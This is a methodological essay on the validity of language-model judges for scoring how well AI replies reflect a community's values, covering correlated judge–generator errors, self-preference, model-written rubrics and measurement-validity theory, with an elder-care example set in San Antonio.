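The judge had the smallest error, but reading the answer and the participant's opinion improved on a simple average by only 0.04 points. The average is hard to beat because some people give high ratings to nearly everything and others to nearly nothing. Most of the judge's accuracy apparently came from knowing how the person had rated other answers, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do in a community where nobody has rated anything yet. Its errors were about the same size for men and women and across ethnic groups, and differed only slightly by political party.

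A developer usually wants to know which model represents people best, not how one participant will rate one answer. For ranking models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and judge scores and describe the judge as a practical proxy for human ratings. For each of the eight models in turn, they replaced that model's human ratings with the judge's, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. The 0.88 is the average of these eight correlations.

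The problem is that seven of the eight scores in each comparison are human on both sides. If the replaced model moves m places, it changes rank by m, and each of the m models it passes changes rank by one. With eight models, the usual formula becomes

rank correlation = 1 − (m² + m) ÷ 84

A model that moves three places therefore still leaves a correlation of 1 − 12 ÷ 84 = 0.86. The published scores make it possible to repeat the test and to try it with replacements that involve no judge at all:

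| What replaces each model's human score | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The judge's score | 0.89 |
| The average human score of the other seven models | 0.91 |
| A random place in the ranking | 0.84 |

The first figure is close to the published 0.88. But giving each model the average of the others does slightly better without using any information about that model, and even giving it a random place yields 0.84. So a correlation of 0.88 in this test is no evidence that the judge can rank models.

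Comparing the two full sets of scores is more informative:

| Model | Human score | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
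| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 62, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 62 ÷ 504 = 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for 36 of the 62, because it moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation would be 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the judge overrated Claude, but a developer who used the judge on new models wouldn't know which to leave out.

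Errors in individual ratings can easily add up to a mistake like this. The algorithm found an average of 9.6 views per political question, and when only one participant holds a view, whether it counts as covered depends on a single predicted rating.

With only eight models, the correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The human ranking is also uncertain, because only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed significantly from the average on these questions. The judge ranked o4-mini second and DeepSeek V3 seventh, which is roughly right. Nobody has yet shown that the judge can rank models, but these data don't show that it is useless.

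The paper's appendix proposes a more modest use of the judge. Developers would let it pick the best four to six candidate models, then ask people about those. It reports that the judge's top two included one of the human top two, its top four included three of the human top four, and its top six included five of the human top six. Random picks would average 0.5, 2 and 4.5 matches. The judge did better each time, but a random pick of four would include at least three of the human top four 24% of the time.

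The appendix also uses the judge to add three newer models to the ranking, and concludes that o4-mini still represents the most views, scoring 0.362 to Grok-4's 0.348. However, the eight older models' scores in that ranking are each exactly 0.004 above their human scores, so the ranking appears to compare people's ratings of o4-mini with the judge's predictions for Grok-4. Using the judge's scores for all the models puts Grok-4 first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet second, GPT-5.1 third and o4-mini fourth.

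## Is the test circular when the judge shares the generator's assumptions?

The judge in the OvertonBench study overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and researchers found the error only because people had rated the same answers. A researcher with only a judge's scores can't catch such a mistake. If a generator wrongly assumes that most Mexican American families are comfortable with care homes and so writes the care-home reply, a judge that makes the same assumption will give the reply a high score.

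How serious the problem is depends on how the two models are related. There are four cases:

- A model judges its own text.
- The judge belongs to the same family as the generator, such as a larger model from the same developer, and had much the same training.
- The judge comes from another developer, but probably learned about San Antonio from many of the same websites and books.
- A model wrote the standard that the judge applies.

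The last case can occur together with any of the others. It is also the easiest to overlook, because the judge may be unrelated to the generator.

### How a shared error cancels out

Imagine a scale for advice on elder care that runs from 0 (the family does everything) to 10 (professionals do everything). Caregivers in San Antonio think, on average, that the advice to the daughter should be at 3. Call this position v. The generator's reply is at v + s + a, where s is an error it shares with the judge and a is an error of its own. The judge compares the reply with its own idea of what caregivers want, which is at v + s + b, where b is the judge's own error. Then

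real error = (v + s + a) − v = s + a

error the judge finds = (v + s + a) − (v + s + b) = a − b

The shared error cancels out. If s = 3, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the reply is at 6.5 and the judge expects 5.5. The real error is 3.5 points, but the judge measures an error of only 1 point.

A shared error can also reverse a ranking. If a caregiver writes a reply that is exactly at 3, the judge scores it as 2.5 points off target and ranks the generator's reply higher. A researcher might then conclude that the generator's replies reflect the community's values better than a caregiver's do.

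Adding judges helps only if some of them don't share s. If they all share it, their individual errors tend to average out but s remains, so a large panel would find an error of about 0.5, which is further from the truth than the single judge's 1. The panel would also look more trustworthy because its members agree. If half the panel didn't share s, the panel's average position would be 4.5, and it would find an error of 2.

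### Do unrelated models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did accurate models from different companies.

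Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figures, since accurate models that gave the same right answer would all be marked wrong. But a judge that shares a model's mistake will miss it, whatever the reason they share it. Kim and colleagues showed this by marking other models against one model's answers. Models less accurate than the judge tended to score too high, especially if they came from the same company as the judge, while more accurate models scored too low.

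Their third test was closer to a judgment about values. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the same pairs. They subtracted their own ratings from the models' and found that the differences correlated at about 0.65 between models, even models from different companies. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because if a researcher rated a résumé too harshly, every model appears too generous, and the researcher's error looks like one the models share.

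Similarity also affects scores for free text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model's answers were to those of each of nine judges, beyond the similarity expected from their accuracy alone. The judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

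All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct, and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

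### Does a judge from another family help?

The obvious remedy is to choose a judge from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps when two models independently decide whether claims are true. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, then

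chance that both accept it = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2%. Making the mistakes less correlated therefore helps a little, but even models with independent mistakes would both accept some false claims.

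The correlations in this example are real averages for pairs of models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26). Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they were related. An accurate judge from the generator's own family may therefore miss fewer errors than a weak judge from another family.

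Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true, so a model that accepted both was wrong about one. A researcher in San Antonio could similarly ask a judge whether the care-home reply respects a family's duty of care, then whether it neglects that duty. If the judge said yes to both, its answers would contradict each other.

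Gorbett and colleagues prove that you can't tell from two models' verdicts alone whether both are right or both consistently call true claims false and false claims true. A detector trained on claims with known answers found many shared mistakes, but it was much less accurate on new kinds of claim.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with right answers. Shared errors about values could be more common, because developers can correct a model's arithmetic during training but seldom have someone from the community, such as a caregiver in San Antonio, to correct its idea of family duty. Generators from many developers do lean towards the secular and self-expressive answers that Zhang and colleagues found.

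### Agreement among judges on open-ended text

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human annotators and 12 model judges compared 2,205 pairs of ordinary chatbot replies in seven languages, on criteria such as relevance, naturalness and overall quality. They could choose either reply or a tie. The five best model judges came from five different developers, yet they agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) much more than with the human annotators (0.28).

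In 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Each judge was wrong in 31 to 40% of comparisons. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have been wrong together in less than 1%.

Not all of these cases are shared misconceptions. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so one unusual choice could count as an error for all five judges. In more than half of the unanimous errors, the annotator saw a tie and the judges picked a winner. The judges' tendency to pick a winner matters less than a shared misunderstanding of what people want, but it would still affect a ranking.

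Voting didn't improve matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, the majority vote of the top five scored 48.9 for matching people's choices, while the best single judge scored 49.4. A vote of all twelve scored 45.7. Gorbett and colleagues cite an analysis by Kohli (2026) that found that nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

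number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.44, the result is 2.0 with nine judges and only 2.3 with a thousand.

Reading the judges' explanations wouldn't reliably reveal a shared error either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations without the replies and asked which verdict each one supported. When a judge was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2% of the time. A judge that approves of the care-home reply could likewise give a convincing explanation of how the reply protects the daughter's health, without accounting for what her family would think.

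### Does a judge prefer its own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text from its model family, more than the text's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a good generator should often prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was right. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

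When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to do so. In mathematics problems where only one of two solutions was correct, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But in the few cases where its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. In those cases, it usually repeated as a judge the mistake it had made as a generator, even when shown the correct solution.

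A judge may favour its own wrong answers because it wrote them, or because the problems are too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the other model's answer just as often, authorship can't explain the preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

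The effect shrank less on more subjective tasks, falling by about 99% for mathematics, 79% for following general instructions and 68% for truthfulness. But for the subjective tasks, other language models had decided which answer was better, so some of the remaining "self-preference" may be disagreement between models about quality.

The result is better evidence that judges don't favor their own answers than that they judge accurately, since a judge can accept another model's wrong answers as readily as its own. Forbidding a model to judge its own output would therefore solve only part of the problem if the new judge had the same weakness.

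Not all models favour their own replies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own replies with others of about equal quality. They took the rate at which a model chose its own reply in both presentation orders and subtracted the rate at which it chose an arbitrarily designated reply when both came from other models. The difference ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own replies, nine favoured the other replies and three were close to neutral.

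Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged which replies were of equal quality. If they overrated Claude's replies, Claude's preference for the alternatives may have been correct. Three human experts agreed with these classifications on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such errors. The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's stylistic preferences. A model that writes in bullet points and favors them when judging will choose its own replies more often, even if it favors them equally in anyone's writing.

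Mikhailov and colleagues' study is more relevant to a community's reaction because it compares judges with people. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a generator from its own family, the judge favoured that generator's text by about 5 to 11 percentage points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own replies but not those of GPT-4, a model from the same family.

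Choosing a judge from another model family is an easy precaution against this bias. In the San Antonio example, it might lower the care-home reply's score by a few points, but a judge with the same mistaken assumption about family duty would still rate the reply favorably.

### When a model writes the standard

In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) trained models to represent five political and three diet communities on Reddit. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments from each community. GPT-4o then wrote open questions and multiple-choice questions, along with a predicted answer for each community. One question was about the main concern over young people using marijuana. GPT-4o gave declining mental health as the answer for a liberal community and marijuana leading to harder drugs as the answer for a conservative one.

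The researchers trained smaller models on the open questions and answers, then tested them on multiple-choice questions from other batches. They scored each model by the share of its answers that matched GPT-4o's answers, which they call "semi-ground truths".

GPT-4o therefore supplied both the training answers and the test answers. If it misread one sarcastic comment in one batch, the mistake would probably not recur in the test. But if it regularly read sarcasm literally, the same distortion would appear in both sets of answers. The test would then reward a model that learned the distortion and could penalize one that understood the community better. In the earlier formula, the occasional misreading belongs to a or b, and the regular one belongs to s.

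He and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling GPT-4o in the prompt to rely on the comments and not on what it already knew about the communities. The answers were also plausible, in that the two right-leaning communities agreed strongly with each other and differed from the left-leaning ones. However, a model relying on political stereotypes would produce the same pattern. The prompt also asked for questions that would draw different responses from the communities, which may have exaggerated how much they differ.

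More importantly, the researchers had people check the semi-ground truths. This is the right kind of safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on what the checkers do. Checkers who read the comments or belong to the community can notice that GPT-4o missed a joke, while those who only ask whether an answer sounds like a conservative may share the model's stereotype.

The method isn't completely circular, because real members wrote the comments. But the test uses only GPT-4o's interpretation of those comments. The same problem could arise in San Antonio if researchers interviewed caregivers and then asked a language model to turn the transcripts into a rubric. The model might record that caregivers want "support" without recording that they want it at home.

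### What a similar judge can still catch

Shared beliefs are often true. Two models may agree that family loyalty matters to many Mexican Americans because both were trained on accurate accounts of it. In that case s is close to zero, and their agreement reflects knowledge. This may be why the judges in the African study ranked the Luo stories so well.

A judge can also catch mistakes that are particular to one text. If a reply says that the daughter has two brothers and then tells her she has nobody to share the care with, a similar model can easily notice the contradiction. Such mistakes are part of a, which doesn't cancel out. Researchers can make them easier to find by asking the judge narrow questions, such as whether the reply recommends a care home.

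Recognising a fault can be easier than avoiding it. Many people who couldn't write a good eulogy can tell when they hear a bad one. In Chen and colleagues' study, judges also favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first, although Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently. But recognising a fault depends on knowing what a good answer looks like. The large Qwen model usually rejected the correct solution even though it could read it, and a judge that misunderstands family duty may likewise reject a reply written by a caregiver.

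One study of cultural knowledge found no sign that judges favoured their own family. Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MemeCULT-1K*, asked models to explain South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for fluency, cultural correctness and relevance to the joke, and three people scored a sample. These are the results when the models had also received a short note on each meme's background:

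| Model that wrote the explanations | People's score | Gemini judge's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.18 | 4.23 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.95 | 3.89 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.63 | 2.81 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 4.32 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.88 | 3.79 | −0.09 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.55 | 3.22 | −0.33 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 2.98 | 2.61 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.80 | 3.38 | −0.42 |
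| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.93 | 2.62 | −0.31 |

Dipto and colleagues argue that the judge didn't favour its own family, because its scores for the two Gemini models were within 0.06 points of people's. This doesn't rule out favouritism, since a judge can also favour related models by scoring the others lower. Google makes the judge and the first three models in the table. On average, the judge scored those three models 0.06 points higher than people did, and the other six 0.20 points lower.

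Model family can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge was most generous to GPT-5 Mini. People also scored only 100 memes per language, while the judge scored them all, so some of the differences may come from the sample. A second judge, Qwen3-32B, scored the two Qwen models 0.27 points lower than people did and the other seven 0.22 points lower, which suggests no favouritism. The study makes strong favouritism unlikely but can't rule out a small advantage for Google's models. It also concerns explanations of jokes, where a judge needs cultural knowledge but doesn't have to weigh one value against another.

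### A lean that personas and examples did not remove

If a judge has the wrong idea of a community, a researcher might try to correct it in the prompt. *Jury Duty* tested two ways of doing this on 626 generated images of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture. Five American and five Chinese raters answered an evaluative question about each image on a five-point scale. An image of food from a convenience store, for example, might suggest low quality to an American and a fresh, reliable meal to someone in China. Raters within each group mostly agreed, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12.

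Six model judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rated the same images. On the Chinese images, their ratings differed from the Chinese raters' by 0.94 points on average and from the American raters' by 1.83 points. The American developers' models were also closer to the Chinese raters, by only a slightly smaller margin than the Chinese developers' models.

The researchers expressed this lean on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' view) to +1 (the American raters' view). Across ten prompts without examples, eight of which assigned an American or Chinese persona, the judges averaged −0.35 on the Chinese images. With an American persona they still averaged −0.20, and five of the six stayed on the Chinese side. Adding five images with human ratings to the ten prompts strengthened the lean to between −0.40 and −0.44, and it made little difference whether American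 or Chinese raters had supplied the examples.

Much of the judges' lean toward the Chinese raters seems to come from rarely giving low scores. Even for images that Americans rated 2 or lower, the judges gave a 1 or 2 at most 24% of the time. The Chinese raters were more generous on most of the disputed images, so a lenient judge would appear to favour them. With other images, the same leniency could favour Americans. *Jury Duty* attributes the rest of the lean to the judges defaulting to one culture's norms, since some of it remained when personas made the judges give low scores more often.

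Because the study used images, it is limited evidence about written advice, but the failure of the examples matters for any attempt to remove the circularity. Even when American raters had supplied the examples, the judges' ratings of the Chinese images moved slightly further from the American raters' ratings. A judge in San Antonio might likewise read five caregivers' ratings of other replies and still give the care-home reply a 4. Researchers noticed the problem in *Jury Duty* because they had kept separate human ratings to compare with the judges'.

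### What breaks the circle?

The test is circular when the judge and the generator share the same assumptions about a community and nothing in the test comes from its members. A high score then shows that the two models agree, but not whether they are right. Using a judge from another developer may reduce self-preference, but neither that nor a larger panel of judges adds the missing information from the community.

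The charge of circularity is much weaker if the judge applies a standard that members wrote. In the San Antonio example, suppose caregivers specify how much outside help is acceptable, and the judge applies their standard with an error of −0.5. It then compares the reply with a position of 2.5 and finds that the reply is off by 4, when it is really off by 3.5. The judge is slightly too harsh, but it no longer misses the main problem.

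Since a judge may not follow the standard, researchers also need ratings from community members that are withheld from the judge. A few ratings are enough to reveal a large shared error. If individual caregivers' positions typically differ from the average by 2 points, the average of eight randomly chosen caregivers is typically off by about 0.7 points. That is precise enough to show that a reply 3.5 points from their average is wrong, though not to distinguish between two good replies.

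Caregivers can also write some of the replies. The researcher would mix these with the generator's, edit them all into a similar style, and have both the judge and other caregivers score them without knowing who wrote which. If the caregivers prefer the human replies and the judge prefers the generator's, the judge probably shares the generator's assumptions. These ratings can later help correct the judge's scores.

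## What evidence shows that a scoring method is valid?

Agreement with caregivers' withheld ratings is an important check on a judge, but it doesn't make the judge valid for every purpose. The judge might rank replies about elder care well enough for a developer to pick the best of three drafts, yet be useless to a San Antonio clinic deciding which replies to send without reading them first.

### Validity belongs to a use of a score

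In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to how people interpret and act on a test's scores, rather than to the test itself. Evidence from one group or setting may not hold for another, so researchers have to keep checking validity.

Messick cites the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats validation as an argument. Researchers write down everything that has to be true for a score to justify a decision, then look for evidence of each assumption. Kane's example was a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. If a clinic wants to send out every reply that scores above 60, it has to assume that:

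- the replies researchers scored resemble the ones the chatbot gives families
- the rubric covers what caregivers care about
- other caregivers in the community would give similar scores
- caregivers find most replies above 60 acceptable
- sending out replies by score doesn't leave some families worse off

The developer can do without the assumption about 60 points, because only the order of the drafts matters.

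The assumption about families' welfare is controversial. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" covers two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for how people use it. For example, a score might correctly show that most caregivers reject care homes. If a clinic therefore withheld all advice about care homes, it would harm families who need one, but the score would still be accurate.

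Messick includes social consequences in validity, but would not call the score invalid in this case either. Harm counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a rubric that leaves out something relevant. Otherwise, it is a policy problem. Either way, the clinic needs to know both whether the score is accurate and whether its rule for using the score is good.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this theory to computing. One of their examples is software that US healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicts how much each patient will cost and uses that as a measure of need. But Black patients had cost much less than white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Better predictions of cost would not have solved the problem, because cost was a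 poor measure of need.

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity. The weakest is face validity, which means only that the scores look plausible. Researchers can turn most of the others into tests of whether a score measures how faithfully a text reflects a community's values.

### Coverage of what members care about

A score can leave out something that matters or include something that doesn't. Messick calls these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A rubric for elder-care advice would have both if it rewarded good writing but left out family duty.

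To test a rubric's coverage, researchers could ask caregivers who haven't seen it why they like or dislike each of 20 replies. If the caregivers gave 50 different reasons and the rubric covered 30 of them, its coverage would be 60%. The missing reasons matter more than the percentage, because if most of them concerned who makes decisions in the family, for example, the researchers would know to add that to the rubric.

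A judge also has to apply the rubric as intended. Messick recommends checking how people arrive at their answers, for instance by asking them to think aloud. A model's explanation of its own score is poor evidence of this, because it may not describe how the model reached the score. Pita therefore proposes splitting the judgment into parts, supporting each part with a quotation from the text, and combining the parts by a published rule (*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

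For the care-home reply, the judge would quote the advice for the mother and the advice about the daughter's job, decide which the reply prioritizes, and compare that with the caregivers' priorities. Caregivers could check each step and object to the rule. These checks wouldn't guarantee a correct score, but they would show whether the judge misread the reply or the researchers misunderstood family duty.

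### Agreement with a different method

If two different methods measure the same thing, their results should be similar. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested this with 348 submissions to the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI, each of which included both free text and answers to survey questions. A large Qwen model read each text five times and rated, from 0 to 5, the respondent's concern about safety, their concern about rights, and the importance they gave to explaining AI decisions.

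The model's ratings were almost identical each time, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99. Repeating them would not have revealed that they correlated only weakly with the same respondents' survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explanations.

The model's ratings could differ from the survey answers even if the model read the texts correctly. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that the model rated how prominently a text expressed a concern, while the survey asked how strongly the respondent felt it. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their texts than in the survey, whereas for public authorities the difference was smaller or reversed. Organisations may stress different concerns when they write publicly to a regulator than when they answer a survey.

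A community may express its values differently in public than in private. A parish newsletter in San Antonio, for example, might praise family care more warmly than its readers would in private. A judge that compared a chatbot's advice with the newsletter could then disagree with caregivers' ratings of that advice, even if it had read both texts correctly. When two methods disagree, researchers first need to check whether both measured the same thing.

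### Separation from fluency

A judge can also agree with members for the wrong reason. If caregivers happen to prefer the better-written replies, a judge that measures only fluency will appear to measure their values. To rule this out, researchers can have the judge and the caregivers each score every reply twice, once for fit with the community's values and once for fluency.

For example, they might find these correlations:

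| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge's values score and caregivers' values score | 0.45 |
| Judge's values score and judge's fluency score | 0.80 |
| Caregivers' values score and caregivers' fluency score | 0.30 |

The correlation of 0.45 is moderate, but the judge's values score is much more closely related to its own fluency score, while caregivers see values and fluency as fairly separate. The judge is probably giving high values scores to good writing, which makes the correlation weaker evidence of success than it would seem on its own.

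*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that model judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. The judge of Igbo answers apparently had this problem, whereas the linguist gave quite different scores for fluency and suitability to the context.

A model judge's correlation with human ratings is also hard to interpret when researchers give the judge different instructions from those the human raters received. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested model judges on SummEval, a standard collection of news summaries with human ratings. One paper gave the judge its own definition of fluency, and another gave none. The third used the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

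### Separation from neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their representation scores with neutrality scores from an earlier study, Model Slant, and found a correlation of −0.41. This suggests that a neutral reply is not always a safe way to respect a divided community.

The negative correlation means that more neutral models tended to represent fewer views. Model Slant gives negative scores to answers that lean towards the Democrats, and all seven models in the comparison had negative scores, so a higher score was closer to zero and more neutral. If Model Slant had reported the size of the lean without its direction, the correlation would have been +0.41.

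The relationship between neutrality and representation is uncertain. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a Kendall correlation, which compares models in pairs, of −0.24. This means that in the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, the more neutral model represented fewer views in 13 pairs and more views in eight. If neutrality and representation were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would occur about 28% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.41 is −0.9 to 0.5.

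Neutrality and feeling represented are unlikely to be nearly the same thing, since their correlation in these data would then be close to +1. Researchers therefore can't use a neutrality score to measure representation. However, these data can't show that neutrality makes people feel less represented.

A chatbot might tell the daughter in San Antonio, "Every family is different, and only you can decide what is right for your mother." Few caregivers would call this biased, but few would feel it expressed their view. A judge that rewards balance could still give it a high score. Researchers could test this better by asking the same caregivers to rate the same replies both for neutrality and for how well they express the caregivers' views.

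### Telling communities apart

According to Messick, expected differences between groups can be especially informative. If a reply reflects the values of Mexican American caregivers in San Antonio, it should score lower for a community that ranks family duties differently. Researchers could test this by having a judge score each reply for both communities. If members of the two communities disagree about a reply but the judge's score hardly changes, the judge is probably measuring general quality.

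The opposite mistake is to find differences that don't exist. Pita describes a study in which language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of 19 codes, the best model's errors depended on characteristics of the person interviewed. Its errors about educational ambition differed enough between refugees and hosts that they could create a false difference between the groups. A smaller model trained on the researchers' own codes made such errors for only one code. A judge that tells communities apart is therefore useful only if members' ratings show the same differences.

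Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, ran an easier test of whether a score could be used to tell if an answer belonged to a particular discussion. Five small language models each answered the same 11,528 questions, posted on the Reddit forum AskReddit in September 2025, and the researchers compared the answers with the community's own replies. They then repeated the comparison after pairing each discussion with an answer to a different question, as if "Globus Terra Prime", one model's new name for Earth, had been posted under a question about the best Pop-Tart flavour.

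They compared several automatic measures. Cosine similarity compares the overall meaning of two texts. BERTScore precision measures how closely the words in an answer match those in a reply in meaning. MoverScore measures how far apart the words of two texts are in meaning. Three model judges also read the community's replies and rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully an answer reflected them.

The table gives differences in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more is usually considered large:

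| Measure | Matched and mismatched answers | Most different pair of generators | The same pair measure, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | about 2 | below 0.1 | negligible |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| MoverScore | in between | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Model judges' faithfulness ratings | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.10 to 0.16 | not reported |

Krishnappa and colleagues see a trade-off between validity (recognising a matching answer) and discrimination (telling generators apart). Cosine similarity recognised matching answers best but gave all five generators nearly the same score. BERTScore precision seemed best at separating generators, but mostly because it gave short answers higher scores.

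After the adjustment for length, the trade-off is less apparent. BERTScore is poor at separating generators and only moderately good at recognising matches, while MoverScore is moderately good at both. The researchers acknowledge that the five generators may have been about equally good. To find out, they would need to include answers that people had already rated as clearly better or worse.

The test of validity is also very easy, because a judge that knows nothing about a community's values can notice that an answer about Earth doesn't belong under a question about Pop-Tarts. The care-home reply and the shared-care reply would both pass, since both are about looking after the daughter's mother. Krishnappa and colleagues recognise that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, and they haven't yet compared the judges' scores with human ratings.

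Researchers in San Antonio could make the test harder in stages, starting with a reply to an unrelated question and then using advice on elder care written for another community. Only the third stage would require the judge to pay attention to values, because its reply would mention the same food, music and prayers as the original but put the daughter's duties in a different order.

### Does the score change when the values change?

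Most tests of model judges check whether a score stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as a new layout. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether judges react to relevant changes. The judges in the study assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed.

Some edits made a claim broader, for instance by extending a result from one population to a wider one. Others made it more certain, for instance by removing "may". A third group changed only the layout, word order or tone. Three people compared the original and edited claims without knowing which was which. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect, and they excluded types of edit that caused too much disagreement.

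The researchers then calculated two figures for each of seven judges:

invariance = irrelevant edits that left the verdict unchanged ÷ all irrelevant edits

sensitivity = relevant edits that changed the verdict ÷ all relevant edits

Both invariance and sensitivity are necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect invariance of 1 but a sensitivity of 0. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked for graded scores and set each judge's threshold so that its invariance was at least 0.90.

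Average invariance was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The judges changed their verdict about six times as often after a relevant edit as after an irrelevant one, but they still missed about two-thirds of the relevant edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%.

All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made a claim more certain. On average, they caught 45% of edits such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of edits that removed words like "may". The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The researchers also had to drop the edits that made claims longer, because their human readers couldn't agree on whether the added words changed the meaning, so the invariance figure may be too favorable.

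Nobody seems to have run this test on values, but the shared-care reply shows how it could work:

| What changes | Original | Edited version | Should the score change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | One paragraph | Three bullet points | No |
| Custom | Cook her caldo de res | Cook her pozole | Probably not |
| Priority | Keep your mother at home for as long as you can keep your job | Keep your job for as long as you can keep your mother at home | Yes |
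| Strength of a duty | Your brothers could take the weekends | Your brothers must take the weekends | Members decide |
| Who has the duty | Ask your brothers to take the weekends | Ask your sisters to take the weekends | Members decide |

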